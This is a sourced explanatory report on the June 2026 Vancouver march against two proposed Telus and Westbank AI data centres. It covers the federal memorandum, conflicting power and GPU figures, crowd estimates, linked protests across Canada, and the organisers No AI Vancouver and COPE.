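# The June 2026 march against proposed AI data centres in Vancouver

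## What was proposed for Vancouver, and who was behind it?

On 27 June 2026, nearly 1,000 people marched from the Vancouver Art Gallery to City Hall against two AI data centres planned for the city, as Phan Nay reported in *Vancouver's Growing Anti-AI Movement* (2026). The property developer Westbank was behind the buildings, and the telecommunications company Telus had intended to run both data centres. Telus withdrew in November 2026. Westbank confirmed the withdrawal in Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner in Westbank's two Vancouver AI data centre projects* (2026) and said it was going ahead with an unnamed new partner. The same month, a newly elected city council voted to address the risks of AI data centres.

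### AI data centres, chips and megawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers that people elsewhere use over a network. An AI data centre holds computers suited to training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model from a large body of data, and running a model means using it to answer requests. Telus sells this computing capacity as a service through its *Sovereign AI Factory*, where customers reserve capacity to adapt and run their own models.

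Telus calls such a building an "AI factory". According to *Steel, concrete, and code*, a report by the Canadian technology news outlet BetaKit, an AI factory trains, tunes and runs models, while a traditional data centre mostly stores and manages data. *Vancouver Getting AI Data Centres* (2026), a commentary in the Vancouver online magazine The Tyee, called the choice of words "telling" and suggested that Telus and Ottawa would face public opposition despite the new name. The two kinds of building do different computing work, but the difference matters little to neighbours because both need a large electricity supply and a way to get rid of heat.

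Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which takes a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI models use much the same arithmetic. The American company Nvidia was to supply the GPUs for the Telus sites.

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures how fast a building uses electricity, so a 26 MW data centre running at full load uses 26 megawatt-hours every hour. The industry measures data centres in megawatts because, as Daily Hive explained, the available power and cooling largely determine how much equipment they can run. The local newsletter Vancity Lookout (2026) cited a toolkit from the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, that equates 50 MW with the electricity use of about 37,500 homes, or 750 homes per megawatt.

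The toolkit also classes data centres above 50 MW as "hyperscale". By its count, Canada had five in operation and at least 96 in development. The building planned for downtown Vancouver, at up to 100 MW, would qualify. No published figure for the one planned for the Mount Pleasant neighbourhood exceeds 50 MW, although The Tyee's commentary called both hyperscale.

The federal government and Telus use "sovereign AI" to mean AI computing located in Canada and under Canadian control. A data centre can be in Canada without being under Canadian control. For example, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, is building a $13-billion data centre campus in Alberta, according to Galea and Castaldo (2026), in *Telus pulls out of two planned Vancouver AI data centres*, a Globe and Mail report. Telus promised that its infrastructure would be in Canada and that Canadians would own, operate and govern it.

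### The announcement of 11 May 2026

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, and Darren Entwistle, then chief executive of Telus, presented the plan on 11 May 2026 at Telus's headquarters in downtown Vancouver. Ravi Kahlon, the provincial minister of jobs and economic growth, and Vancouver's mayor, Ken Sim, attended in support. In its release that day, Telus (2026) described a "cluster" of three sites: two new AI data centres in Vancouver and an expansion of its existing one in Kamloops, a city in the interior of British Columbia.

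Telus was to equip and operate the data centres, and Westbank and its partners were to develop the two Vancouver buildings. Daily Hive's *Telus to build massive AI data centres at two Westbank properties* (2026) traces Telus and Westbank's partnership to Telus Garden, the office and residential complex they completed in 2015, where Telus still has its headquarters. Westbank had a second interest in the downtown project because it owns part of Creative Energy, the private utility whose steam plant sits on the site and would take the data centre's waste heat.

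Telus buys the chips itself and sells computing time through its own cloud service, whereas Bell rents its new AI data centres to specialist computing companies such as CoreWeave (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back Telus's AI data-centre expansion in B.C.*). Telus had started doing this at its first facility, in Rimouski, Quebec, which it said was sold out.

The federal part of the plan came through a programme called Enabling Large-Scale Sovereign AI Data Centres. The federal budget of November 2025 gave Solomon a mandate to look for promising projects and negotiate memoranda of understanding with the companies behind them. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, took proposals from 15 January to 15 February 2026. On its programme page, the department asked for total planned capacity above 100 MW and said it would prefer projects with a clear path to completion,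 Indigenous participation, low environmental impact and Canadian suppliers. On the figures released in May, none of Telus's three sites exceeds 100 MW alone, so the proposal met the capacity requirement only by combining them.

Solomon said that the government had received 160 proposals and that Telus's was the first it was announcing. Ottawa had promised little. A memorandum of understanding records that two parties intend to work together, and those in this programme are expressly non-binding. The Government of Canada (2026) said in its release that it would "explore mechanisms" for getting large data centres built, and added, "No funding has yet been committed or distributed." Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) had already told investors in January that the government had given few details of how a memorandum would lead to support.

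Hemmadi likewise found no final deal on 11 May, and no amount or terms for federal money. He noted that Ottawa might help by buying computing capacity for its own use, as Solomon had suggested, and that it had already awarded the Canadian AI company Cohere $240 million to buy processing power at a CoreWeave facility in Ontario. *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C.* (2026), a Canadian Press report carried by meadowlakeNOW, mentions a federal commitment of $2 billion over five years, but that sum is national, and the federal release assigned none of it to Telus.

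Even the memorandum's status is a little unclear. The federal release refers only to "advancing work" with Telus and doesn't mention a signature. Galea and Castaldo wrote in November that Solomon and Entwistle had referred in May to a signed memorandum, but that the two sides had still not settled its terms. On either account, Telus had Ottawa's public backing and an opening to negotiate, but no claim on public money.

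### The three sites

The smaller Vancouver project is in Mount Pleasant, a neighbourhood of more than 30,000 people. It would convert M3, an office building at 111 East 5th Avenue and 2060 Quebec Street, into a data centre. The building dates from 1977 and for more than a decade housed part of the headquarters of Hootsuite, a social media software company. Westbank once planned to add three office floors on top. It has now applied to fill the office levels and two levels of underground parking with computers and supporting equipment, and to put a café on the ground floor.

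Published descriptions of the proposed building differ on its height and floor area. Daily Hive reports six storeys, while the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), a staff report dated 30 June, describes three. Daily Hive gives the data centre's area as 77,000 square feet, and BetaKit gives it as 100,000. City staff estimated about 125,000, compared with the applicant's estimate of roughly 89,000, because they counted the underground levels that would hold equipment. They also noted that Westbank had not supplied detailed floor plans. A Westbank spokesperson told BetaKit that the project would upgrade a data centre already on the site, but the staff report describes an existing office building on land where the zoning does not allow data centres.

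Telus planned to open this site at the end of 2026 and enlarge it through 2028. (Hemmadi says it would start in the last quarter of 2027, which looks like a mistake, since Telus, BetaKit and The Canadian Press all say 2026.) The 2026 date was ambitious because the site still needed a rezoning, a council decision to change what the land may be used for. In July, council postponed that decision until after the October election, as Daily Hive reported in *Telus-Westbank AI data centre decision punted until after Vancouver election* (2026).

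**Downtown.** The larger project is a 10-storey, 400,000-square-foot building at 150 West Georgia Street, beside BC Place stadium. It would stand directly on top of Creative Energy's steam plant, which heats more than 200 downtown buildings. This project also began as offices, and in 2020 Westbank won approval for a 17-storey tower with 583,000 square feet of office space. The office market weakened after the pandemic, and the developer switched to a hotel and residential tower with a data centre in its base, then dropped the hotel and the homes. Only a six-storey entertainment pavilion next to the stadium seems to survive from the original plan. Telus expected the data centre to open in 2029.

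That history helps explain Westbank's part in the plan. It had two central properties where it had dropped plans for more office space, and a tenant that wanted a lot of electricity and floor area.

Telus's existing data centre in Kamloops covers 215,000 square feet and, according to BetaKit, has room for up to 12,500 GPUs. Its expansion was due to come into service in late 2026. The site was never part of the Vancouver dispute, but most of the totals that Telus and the newspapers have published include its power and chips, which causes some of the confusion over those totals. Telus has kept the Kamloops project since leaving the other two.

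| Site | Floor area | Planned opening (May 2026) | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant (office conversion) | 77,000 to 125,000 sq ft, depending on the source | End of 2026, growing through 2028 | 13,000 | 26 MW in BetaKit; up to 40 MW in the City of Vancouver report |
| Downtown (new building) | 400,000 sq ft | 2029 | More than 50,000 | Up to 100 MW |
| Kamloops (expansion) | 215,000 sq ft | Late 2026 | Up to 12,500 | Up to 25 MW |
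| All three, according to Telus | Not given | Full scale by 2032 | More than 60,000 | 85 MW at first, over 150 MW by 2032 |

### Why the power figures conflict

The press figures for the three sites add up to 151 MW, which agrees with Telus's "over 150 MW" for 2032. When Telus made the announcement, it had secured 85 MW from BC Hydro, the provincially owned electricity company. If the two smaller sites took their full 25 and 26 MW first, 34 MW would remain for the downtown building, which was designed to reach 100 MW. Telus would then still need to secure about two-thirds of that building's eventual supply, at a time when the province was making new data centres compete for a limited allocation of power.

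The Mount Pleasant figures are harder to reconcile. BetaKit, Hemmadi and Vancity Lookout all put the site at 26 MW, while city staff, citing Westbank's own application, gave its expected demand as "up to 40 MW". Those figures are equivalent to the demand of 19,500 and 30,000 homes. The lower figure may cover only the computers, and the higher one the whole building, including cooling and other equipment. But that equipment would then add more than 50 percent to the computers' demand, which seems inconsistent with Telus's claim that its cooling would use 80 percent less energy than a traditional data centre's. Alternatively, 40 MW may be a ceiling that leaves room for growth. The documents do not explain the difference. The city's figure is the safer one for judging the effect on the neighbourhood because it comes from the application that council has to decide on.

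The chip counts also differ. The figures for the individual sites add up to at least 75,500 GPUs, well above the "more than 60,000" that Telus gave for the whole cluster. Galea and Castaldo reported some 63,000 chips for the two Vancouver sites alone, which matches BetaKit's 13,000 and 50,000. Telus may have left Kamloops out of its total, or may have expected to fill only part of the space there.

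Galea and Castaldo also gave the two Vancouver sites a combined draw of up to 163 MW, but no combination of the published site figures adds up to that number. The two buildings total 126 MW using the press figures, or 140 MW using the city's higher figure for Mount Pleasant. Adding Kamloops brings those totals to 151 MW and 165 MW. The Globe and Mail itself had reported over 150 MW for all three sites in May, according to Stockwatch's summary in *Globe says Telus plans data centre expansion in B.C.* (2026). The 163 MW figure may come from a later or more detailed plan, but it is a poor basis for calculations without a breakdown.

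Another reason to treat the site figures as approximate is that each works out to exactly 2 kilowatts per GPU (25 MW for 12,500 chips, 26 MW for 13,000 and 100 MW for 50,000). This suggests that someone multiplied chip counts by a rule of thumb rather than making engineering estimates for three quite different buildings. Telus's plans have also changed since then. In November, it told Daily Hive that Kamloops would reach 20 MW by the end of 2028, less than the 25 MW reported in May.

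### The promoters' case

Telus and the federal government argued first that Canada needs its own computing capacity. Canadian companies and researchers need GPUs to train or run large models, and Solomon said the project would give them access "while keeping Canadian data, intellectual property and economic advantage on Canadian soil". "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars," he told reporters, but he argued that the country had to accept some risk to stay competitive.

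Entwistle cited the "completely sold out" facility in Rimouski as evidence of demand. It is fair evidence that Canadian customers exist, but it doesn't establish how many, because according to Hemmadi, Telus started there with 500 GPUs, less than a hundredth of what it proposed for British Columbia. Telus did say it would build in stages as demand grew, which would have limited its losses if customers had not appeared.

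The security argument was that sensitive information is safer in Canadian hands. After the first protest in May, a Telus representative described the project to Daily Hive as "a critical national asset" that would protect the country's most sensitive data (*Protest march to stop Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic*, 2026). Avi Lewis, leader of the federal New Democratic Party, questioned the security argument the day after the announcement because Telus itself relies on American firms such as Google Cloud to move and store data. Telus promised that only Canadian teams would handle oversight, management, technical support and incident response. This would keep day-to-day operation in Canada but would not remove the dependence on Nvidia for the chips. Solomon did not claim that it would. "Sovereignty is not solitude," he said, adding that Canadians would go on using foreign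 services such as ChatGPT.

Sim's reason for putting the data centres in the middle of a city was latency, the delay between sending a request to a computer and getting a reply. He said that the next generation of AI applications would need delays so short "that only urban infrastructure can deliver" them. Some uses of AI may well need that, but training a model does not, because nobody is waiting for an answer at each step, and training was among the uses Telus advertised for the cluster. Telus had also put one of the three sites in Kamloops, far from most of its likely customers. The promoters' better reason for a central location was that a data centre can only heat buildings close enough to share a pipe network with it. Westbank's founder, Ian Gillespie, called reusing the heat "effectively using every electron twice".

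Telus put the project's value at $9 billion, and most news reports repeated the figure, but its basis is not public. The Telus release uses the figure in two different ways. Entwistle speaks of "injecting $9 billion into the Canadian economy", and a later passage promises "approximately $9 billion in economic value to British Columbia". Both could be true only if the whole national gain fell within British Columbia. The release does not explain how the figure was calculated, who estimated it or over what period the money would arrive, or specify whether it is construction spending, customers' revenue or some wider measure of economic output.

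The difference matters because money spent on equipment is not the same as income for Canadians. If the total includes the purchase of tens of thousands of GPUs, a good part of it would go to Nvidia in the United States. The Canadian Press reported that no one had released the project's costs, so there was no budget to compare the estimate with. The estimate is best read as a company's forecast about its own investment, and Telus's release carries the usual warning to investors that results may differ materially from its forward-looking statements.

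BetaKit reported that the data centres in Kamloops and at the two Vancouver sites would together create 1,000 jobs during construction and development and 525 permanent jobs.

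## What happened at the march on 27 June 2026?

The marchers gathered at the Vancouver Art Gallery downtown, walked south over the Cambie Bridge and ended outside City Hall. Most of the detail comes from two articles. Phan Nay interviewed marchers as they walked. Buchannon and Gupta (2026), in *In cities across Canada, hundreds gather to oppose unchecked AI data centre*, described the march in Vancity Lookout as part of a wider Canadian movement. Daily Hive had published plans for the march five days earlier, and the later articles confirm only some of them.

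### From the Art Gallery to City Hall

No AI Vancouver, the residents' group that organised the march, called people to the Art Gallery for 1 p.m. It had first planned to start at Waterfront Station and go to the downtown site, 150 West Georgia Street, before crossing the bridge, according to Daily Hive's *Huge protest against Vancouver AI data centres sparks response from Telus* (2026), published in late May. That site is a few blocks from the bridge's northern end, so the marchers probably came close to it anyway, but neither article on the day mentions a stop there.

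South of the bridge, the march followed Cambie Street, where Phan Nay heard the crowd chanting "no data centres". He also saw a sign about how much people had already taken from the land, which ended, "Do you really need the water next?" The woman carrying it, Kiana, asked him not to print her last name. She told him "I hate AI" and said there was nothing good about it.

Chuck Wright had more local reasons, as he and his partner live in Mount Pleasant, two blocks from the proposed data centre there. He worried about how much water it would use while the region was under Stage 3 restrictions (limits on water use during a shortage), and about how its electricity demand would affect the climate. Telus had promised measures to reduce both, but Phan Nay reported that these had not changed Wright's mind. Wright also feared for jobs. He did not want the province to meet rising power demand with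 more hydro dams and investment in liquefied natural gas, and spoke of "half-baked ideas that aren't going to hold up in the future".

Water restrictions had tightened since the first march. In late May, the group's founder, Torin LaRocque, was still referring to Stage 2 restrictions. By the second march, residents were hearing about a new industrial water user while living under stricter limits themselves, which may help explain why water came up so readily in the interviews.

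Daily Hive had warned of traffic disruption throughout downtown and in Fairview, the district around City Hall. It asked the Vancouver Police Department about road closures, but its article contains no reply. Before the first march, in May, Constable Megan Lui said the police were working with the organiser and would have officers monitoring the route, according to Daily Hive's *Massive protest march against Vancouver AI data centres to impact weekend traffic*. The police may well have done the same in June, but her statement covered only the May event.

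An organiser's comment about a July rally suggests that the June march held up traffic. Guerric Haché of No AI Vancouver called the stationary format planned for July "a plus for drivers, as traffic will no longer be affected", in Daily Hive's *Huge protest rally against Vancouver AI data centres happening this weekend* (2026). Neither Phan Nay nor Vancity Lookout reported any arrests or clashes.

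### Who spoke, and who was there

Daily Hive's advance notice named four speakers for the gathering at City Hall and promised more. They were:

- Emily Lowan, leader of the provincial Green Party
- Stephanie Allen, candidate for mayor of Vancouver
- Solomon Yi-Kieran, candidate for city council
- Eddy Pedreira, a digital artist and president of the Canadian Animation Guild, a union

Allen and Yi-Kieran attended. Vancity Lookout published a photograph of them outside City Hall with Sean Orr, a sitting councillor whom the advance notice had not listed. All three belong to the Coalition of Progressive Electors (COPE), a municipal party that was campaigning for the October election on a halt to data centre construction. The caption places them at the protest but doesn't say whether any of them spoke. Allen and Yi-Kieran probably did, since the organisers had put them on the programme, but there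 is no such indication for Orr.

It is less certain that Lowan and Pedreira attended, because neither article on the march mentions them as present. Both spoke on other days. Lowan spoke at City Hall after the first march, on 23 May, as did Yi-Kieran. Pedreira told a crowd that AI "can be stopped" on 8 July, at a meeting of more than 100 people in the Russian Hall in East Vancouver.

Orr's attendance also mattered because he sat on the council that would have to decide on the Mount Pleasant rezoning. In an email to Vancity Lookout, he was more cautious than the marchers chanting on Cambie Street. He called the concerns he was hearing "very visceral", said he did not want a knee-jerk reaction, and asked for due diligence. Among other things, he wanted to know who would pay for upgrades to the electricity grid and whether the buildings would become outdated as chips improved. He did not tell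 the newsletter that he would vote against the project.

### How many people marched

Phan Nay's "nearly 1,000" is the most precise estimate by a journalist, but he did not explain who had counted or how. Haché told Daily Hive in July that the organisers put the June crowd slightly higher, at 1,000 to 1,200. The Breach's *Inside the rising country-wide movement against AI data centres* gives only "hundreds", which is consistent with a figure just under 1,000.

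Crowd estimates for the first march vary more. CP24's *Hundreds march in opposition to AI data centres in Vancouver* (2026), a report from the CTV television network's news service, describes a crowd that "appeared to number in the hundreds". Other outlets gave more specific estimates.

| Source | First march, 23 May | Second march, 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Phan Nay | About 500 | Nearly 1,000 |
| No AI Vancouver, quoted by Daily Hive | 500 to 700 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
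| Daily Hive, two days after the first march | 750 | No figure |
| Vancity Lookout | More than 500 | No figure |
| CP24 | Hundreds | No figure |
| The Breach | No figure | Hundreds |

None of these sources describes a counting method. The estimates may not be independent, because reporters often get such figures from the organisers. Organisers usually have a reason to guess high, but No AI Vancouver later gave a range for May that was below the 750 Daily Hive printed at the time, so the group does not seem to have always inflated its numbers.

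The second march was larger whichever numerical estimates are compared, but the amount of growth is uncertain. Phan Nay's two figures suggest that attendance roughly doubled. The organisers' ranges allow for growth of between about 40 percent (700 to 1,000) and 140 percent (500 to 1,200). If Daily Hive was right about May and Phan Nay about June, the crowd grew by only about a third. "Nearly 1,000" is a reasonable estimate for 27 June, though it could easily be off by one or two hundred.

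Online support grew much faster than attendance. The group's petition had just over 1,400 signatures shortly before the first march and nearly 14,000 five days before the second. The petition is a weaker guide than attendance to how many Vancouver residents cared strongly about the issue, because people can sign from anywhere and signing takes far less effort than marching on a Saturday afternoon.

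### The national day of action

Haché told Vancity Lookout that groups had coordinated demonstrations the same day in 13 other cities, spread over British Columbia, Alberta, Saskatchewan, Ontario and New Brunswick. That number comes from him alone, but other notices and reports identify six of the places:

- **Alberta:** Residents of the town of Olds and nearby communities joined protests in Calgary, Red Deer and Edmonton, according to Kayla Piccinin, an Olds resident.
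- **Saskatchewan:** Regina had a panel discussion, protest and potluck planned in Victoria Park, and Moose Jaw a two-hour protest at its city hall, as Miller (2026), in *National day of protest for AI data centres on Saturday*, reported the day before. An organiser later confirmed that the Regina protest took place.
- **Ontario:** Hamilton's event was an outdoor meeting in front of City Hall with Indigenous, labour and environmental speakers, which a public-sector union advertised in PSAC Ontario's *DATA AI centres don't grow in Ontario*.

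The Moose Jaw and Hamilton events are known only from advance notices. The day included both marches and public meetings, as the programmes in Regina and Hamilton show, and the number of cities is a poor guide to how many people took part.

No single organisation ran the actions on 27 June. The Council of Canadians' *From the Ground Up* (2026) invited communities to start "their own decentralized actions" that day. The same notice lists LaRocque as a speaker alongside campaigners from Alberta, Hamilton, the Ontario village of Burk's Falls and Lorneville in New Brunswick. No AI Vancouver had chosen the date by 25 May, and Daily Hive did not mention a national day in its report then or in its notice of 22 June. The Vancouver march therefore looks like a local event that became part of a national one, though the available accounts do not show who first proposed the shared date.

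The campaigns also had practical links. Nick Tsergas, a health journalist in Hamilton, had built a website for the campaign there, and by July campaigners in a dozen cities were using it for their own campaigns. Cameron Caughlin, an Alberta art student who helped found the group Alberta Anti AI, told The Breach that the communities shared a group chat and helped one another when they could. The Breach is sympathetic to the movement, and its board president, Dru Oja Jay, is also executive director of the Council of Canadians. It is a good source on what organisers were doing and thinking, but less neutral on the merits of the projects.

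The largest of the disputes is in Olds, Alberta, where the company Synapse has proposed ten data centres and ten gas power plants on one piece of land. The plants would have a combined capacity of 1,400 MW, about ten times the full demand of the two Vancouver sites. Piccinin, who is active in a residents' group called the Olds Transparency Project, told Vancity Lookout that the development would begin about 130 metres from her front door. She doubted that a small town had enough roads, classrooms, housing and emergency services for years of construction. She also said she was "not necessarily anti-AI."

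Olds is one of many data centre proposals in Alberta. The Breach cites a York University study that found the province had 93 percent of Canada's planned data centre capacity, and attributes this largely to cheap electricity from natural gas. It also reports that Alberta exempts data centres from otherwise routine environmental impact assessments. Flora Mejia, of Red Deer, responded with House of Commons petition e-7427, which had gathered more than 12,000 signatures. The petition asks for an immediate federal moratorium on proposed hyperscale AI data centres in Alberta. It names the Olds project and Wonder Valley, an even larger scheme promoted by the businessman Kevin O'Leary.

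The telecommunications company Bell proposed a 300 MW data centre in Sherwood, a rural municipality just outside Regina, Saskatchewan. Mairin Loewen, a policy researcher at Urban Climate Leadership, told The Breach that the data centre would use more power than all the homes in Regina. This is plausible, since 300 MW would supply 225,000 homes at the toolkit's rate of 750 homes per megawatt.

The protest on 27 June was the fourth that No Data Centres on Treaty Land had organised there, according to Taya Triffo, one of the group's organisers. The name refers to the treaties between the Crown and First Nations that cover the area. Opponents' concerns included treaty obligations, water, noise, power costs and government accountability. One opponent, whom Vancity Lookout identified only as Lynn, said the issue had brought together urban and rural, Indigenous and non-Indigenous residents. "We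 deserve to have basic answers about a project of this size," she said. Chiong (2026) reported in *Community rallies against the AI data centre* that the data centre was under construction when people marched in Regina again on 3 October.

Developers had proposed three data centres in Hamilton, Ontario, and 1,688 residents commented on one of them, a hyperscale project by Slate Asset Management. Hundreds of people filled the council chamber in early June. On 24 June, three days before the national day, the council advanced a one-year moratorium on data centre development, which it could extend for another year. A final vote on the bylaw was due in July. Campaigners in Vancouver could point to this recent Canadian example when they asked their own council for a pause.

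### A "country-wide democratic gap"?

Anne Pasek holds a research chair at Trent University in Ontario and studies data centres and climate politics. She told Vancity Lookout that the simultaneous protests in such different places pointed to a "country-wide democratic gap" around hyperscale development. In her view, developers move quickly and the approval rules do not match the size of their projects. "Communities don't have the information, processes and time they need" to weigh the costs and benefits, she said.

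Much of what residents said fits Pasek's account. In Vancouver, Haché said people felt that the data centres had "been imposed on them", and many Mount Pleasant residents told Vancity Lookout that they had not known what the rezoning application was for until Telus and federal officials announced the project. Nrinder Nann, a Hamilton councillor, made the same point, telling The Breach that Hamilton's industrial zoning rules, which are more than a decade old, "never even imagined" land use on this scale. The City of Vancouver replied that it had followed its standard approval process for both sites. Pasek's criticism, however, is that the standard rules are inadequate for projects like these, not that the city broke them.

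But her explanation covers only part of the opposition. Piccinin objected to having power plants beside her home, and more consultation would not move them. Kiana would presumably have opposed an AI data centre no matter how carefully council had reviewed it. Caughlin joined the movement because she believes AI threatens artists' livelihoods. The Breach cites an Angus Reid poll in which 68 percent of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, which suggests that many people dislike the data centres themselves as well as the way governments approve them.

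More information may increase opposition. In Winnipeg, Christie Little learned from a social media post that a company wanted to build a 500 MW data centre near her home. She started a petition that drew more than 13,500 signatures, and Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, rejected the project. Closing the gap that Pasek describes would give residents a fairer chance to judge these proposals, but it might not make them more willing to accept them.

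Pasek predicted that without changes "the protests are only going to grow stronger". The protests continued, and the march in Regina on 3 October was part of another national day of protest, this time with demonstrations in the United States as well.

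## Who organised the march?

No AI Vancouver was less than seven weeks old when it led the march of 27 June. Its founder, Torin LaRocque, an 18-year-old university student, told Vancity Lookout that he had never attended a protest before he organised one. By June he was working with two political parties, a union and a national advocacy group, all with far more campaigning experience.

### How No AI Vancouver began

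LaRocque had been following the spread of data centres in the United States before he heard of any plans for Vancouver. He told The Martlet, a student newspaper at the University of Victoria, that when he learned of Telus's plans, he decided that "if no one else was going to do it, someone had to". He and a friend, Mary Easton, put up posters around the city and publicised a march on Instagram. The march took place on 23 May, 12 days after the announcement.

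Phan Nay (2026) reported in *Got Questions About AI Data Centres in Vancouver?* that LaRocque also met other worried residents through the posters, and that they helped him organise the march. Phan Nay described LaRocque as a resident of North Vancouver, a separate municipality across the harbour, while Daily Hive and The Martlet placed him in Vancouver itself. If Phan Nay is right, the founder probably could not vote in the council election that his group later tried to influence.

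Two other organisers spoke for the group. Guerric Haché, 36, explained its plans and tactics to reporters from late June, and Alex Carson addressed a public meeting in July.

In August, LaRocque said the "team" had 300 to 400 people. He did not say who counted as part of it. The number is high for a three-month-old group and would equal at least 30 percent of Phan Nay's estimate for the June crowd. It may include everyone who had volunteered for an event or joined an online chat, with a much smaller number doing the regular work.

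### The march of 23 May

The first march had a looser plan than the second. The organisers scheduled poster-making at Victory Square for 11 a.m. and offered some supplies. Marchers met at Waterfront Station, on the northern edge of downtown, at 1 p.m. and walked down Granville Street and over the bridge to Granville Island. The route that LaRocque had given Daily Hive the day before ended there, but the crowd went on to City Hall for speeches. Estimates of the crowd's size range from 500 to 750.

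CP24 reported that people carried signs about water use, corporate interests and "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI. The North Star's *Protesters oppose new data centres in Vancouver* reported chants including "Fund people not AI" and "Evict Ken Sim". Sim, the mayor, had appeared at the Telus announcement and was up for re-election in October. Both outlets noted that the crowd was young. James Choi, a marcher who had recently graduated from college, told The North Star that he expected AI to eliminate entry-level jobs.

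LaRocque spoke at City Hall alongside provincial Green leader Lowan and COPE's Yi-Kieran. He told the crowd that the protest did not end that day and asked people to continue it online, in person and by signing the petition. He admitted to Daily Hive that some marchers had doubted the protest would bring change, though he thought most were hopeful. Yi-Kieran later told The Martlet that they too had not expected the first or second march to change anything.

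Telus contacted Daily Hive within hours of the march. It defended the project as a national asset and listed environmental measures such as closed-loop cooling and the reuse of waste heat. This answered LaRocque's main complaint, which was about the environment. The published reply did not address Lowan's complaint, made to CP24 that day, that governments were "charging ahead" with "no community consultation".

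Before the march, LaRocque told Daily Hive that the city would be "unable to ignore" the issue if enough people signed and protested. The company responded quickly, which suggests it was already following the issue.

### What the allies contributed

Sean Orr, a sitting COPE councillor, joined both marches, and COPE candidates were willing to speak. COPE also ran its own petition and held town halls, which Yi-Kieran said were meant to teach people how to mobilise. In July it prepared members to speak against the Mount Pleasant rezoning at a public hearing, which council then postponed.

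The issue came at a convenient time for COPE. In an edition of the party's *ORR Report* newsletter written soon after the Telus announcement, Orr asked whether Vancouver residents would choose to spend their energy and space on data centres. He also celebrated the party's choice of Stephanie Allen as its candidate for mayor, and of Yi-Kieran and the rest of its slate for council.

Yi-Kieran told The Martlet that COPE was "the first party that started calling for a moratorium". That may be true of the municipal parties, but the provincial Greens made the same call on 13 May, two days after the announcement and ten days before the first march.

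Emily Lowan announced the B.C. Greens' position at Web Summit Vancouver, a technology conference. She wanted construction to stop until governments understood and regulated the environmental, health and data risks, according to the party's *Emily Lowan Calls for Moratorium on AI Data Centres* (2026). Her involvement took the dispute beyond City Hall. Council decides on rezonings, but Lowan, as a provincial politician, could press the province to limit how much electricity data centres receive, which council cannot do.

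The B.C. Greens are separate from the Green Party of Vancouver, which contests city elections. Hyslop (2026) found in *Where Do Vancouver Parties Stand on AI?* that the municipal party shared many of the concerns but still had no official position on data centres in August. Lowan's speeches therefore did not commit the Greens running for council to a position.

**The Canadian Animation Guild**, whose president is Eddy Pedreira, brought experience of bargaining over AI. It is Local 938 of the entertainment union IATSE and represents animation workers in British Columbia, according to *Welcome Canadian Animation Guild!* (2022), a notice from the local labour council (VDLC). The Tyee (2025) reported that Vancouver animators were able to negotiate their own protections after the 2023 Hollywood strikes ended with limits on studios' use of AI.

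Those limits covered the use of AI at particular studios, and a union contract cannot stop a developer from building a data centre. But the guild's concerns were close to those of No AI Vancouver. The group's press release before the June march began with the copying of artists' work, then turned to power and water, according to extracts published by Daily Hive.

**The Council of Canadians** connected Vancouver with campaigns elsewhere. On 22 May, the day before the first march, it brought together about 270 people, including researchers, union organisers and opponents of data centres, for a meeting described in its *Civil Society Summit on the AI Industry*. On 25 June it held a one-hour webinar at which LaRocque and organisers from four other campaigns were due to describe their successes and difficulties. The Council also planned to release a toolkit there for residents who wanted to resist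 a data centre.

The Council describes itself as nonpartisan and says that individual donors provide almost all its funding. Its webinar came more than a month after the first Vancouver march, so it helped to spread a campaign that local people had already started. The Council was still working with local campaigners in November, when it presented an evening with the author Paris Marx, with No AI Vancouver as a local partner, according to Ecosocialists Vancouver's *HYPERSCALE in Vancouver* (2026).

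### Two petitions

No AI Vancouver promoted the petition *STOP the Vancouver AI Data Centre from being built* but does not seem to have created it. The petition went up on Change.org on 12 May, the day after the Telus announcement. Grace Barrett, of the suburban city of Surrey, posted its updates and probably started it. No report on the group names her as an organiser.

The petition asks the city and the province to stop the project, which it treats as a single "AI centre". It objects mainly to the centre's water use, which it puts at 55,000 to 70,000 litres a day and contrasts with the limits on watering gardens.

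Two days after the first march, Barrett (2026) posted an update, *STAGE TWO*, asking signers to write to their representatives in the provincial legislature. She listed 14 of them: 11 from the governing New Democratic Party, a Green, a Conservative and an independent. She also gave contact details for the premier and the prime minister, but not for city councillors, although council would decide on the rezoning.

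COPE's petition calls for a moratorium and for clearer estimates of the Telus data centres' environmental impact. The party set a goal of 10,000 signatures.

| Date (2026) | Change.org petition | COPE petition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Over 1,400 | No figure | Daily Hive |
| 25 May | Over 6,500 | No figure | Barrett |
| 22 June | Nearly 14,000 | No figure | Daily Hive |
| 10 July | No figure | Over 8,000 | Phan Nay |
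| 23 July | Over 17,000 | No figure | Daily Hive |
| August | No figure | Nearly 10,000 | The Martlet |

The Change.org petition gained about 5,000 signatures in the three days around the first march, or about 1,700 a day. It then averaged about 270 a day until 22 June and 100 a day over the following month, even though the second march was larger. The first jump may look steeper than it was, because news reports sometimes used old counts. On 25 May, for example, Phan Nay reported "more than 1,200" signatures, while Barrett reported over 6,500. Still, most of the people the campaign could easily reach online had probably signed by the end of June.

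These numbers show that the plan angered thousands of people soon after they heard of it, but not how many of the signers could vote in Vancouver. Adding the two totals could count some people twice, because anyone could sign both petitions. People could also sign without checking the water figure.

A petition also doesn't count people who disagree. *'We Want a Role'* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that city staff received far fewer responses to the Mount Pleasant rezoning, 579 in all, but that some favoured the data centre. It also cites a Simon Fraser University survey of 1,000 British Columbians, in which 65 percent said that AI's potential risks outweighed its potential benefits. The survey was about AI in general, but it is better evidence of how common such worries were because its respondents had not come forward to object.

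### How independent was the group?

The June march took place less than four months before the municipal election of 17 October. Three of the four announced speakers were politicians, including two COPE candidates. A voter could reasonably have wondered whether COPE was running the campaign against the data centres.

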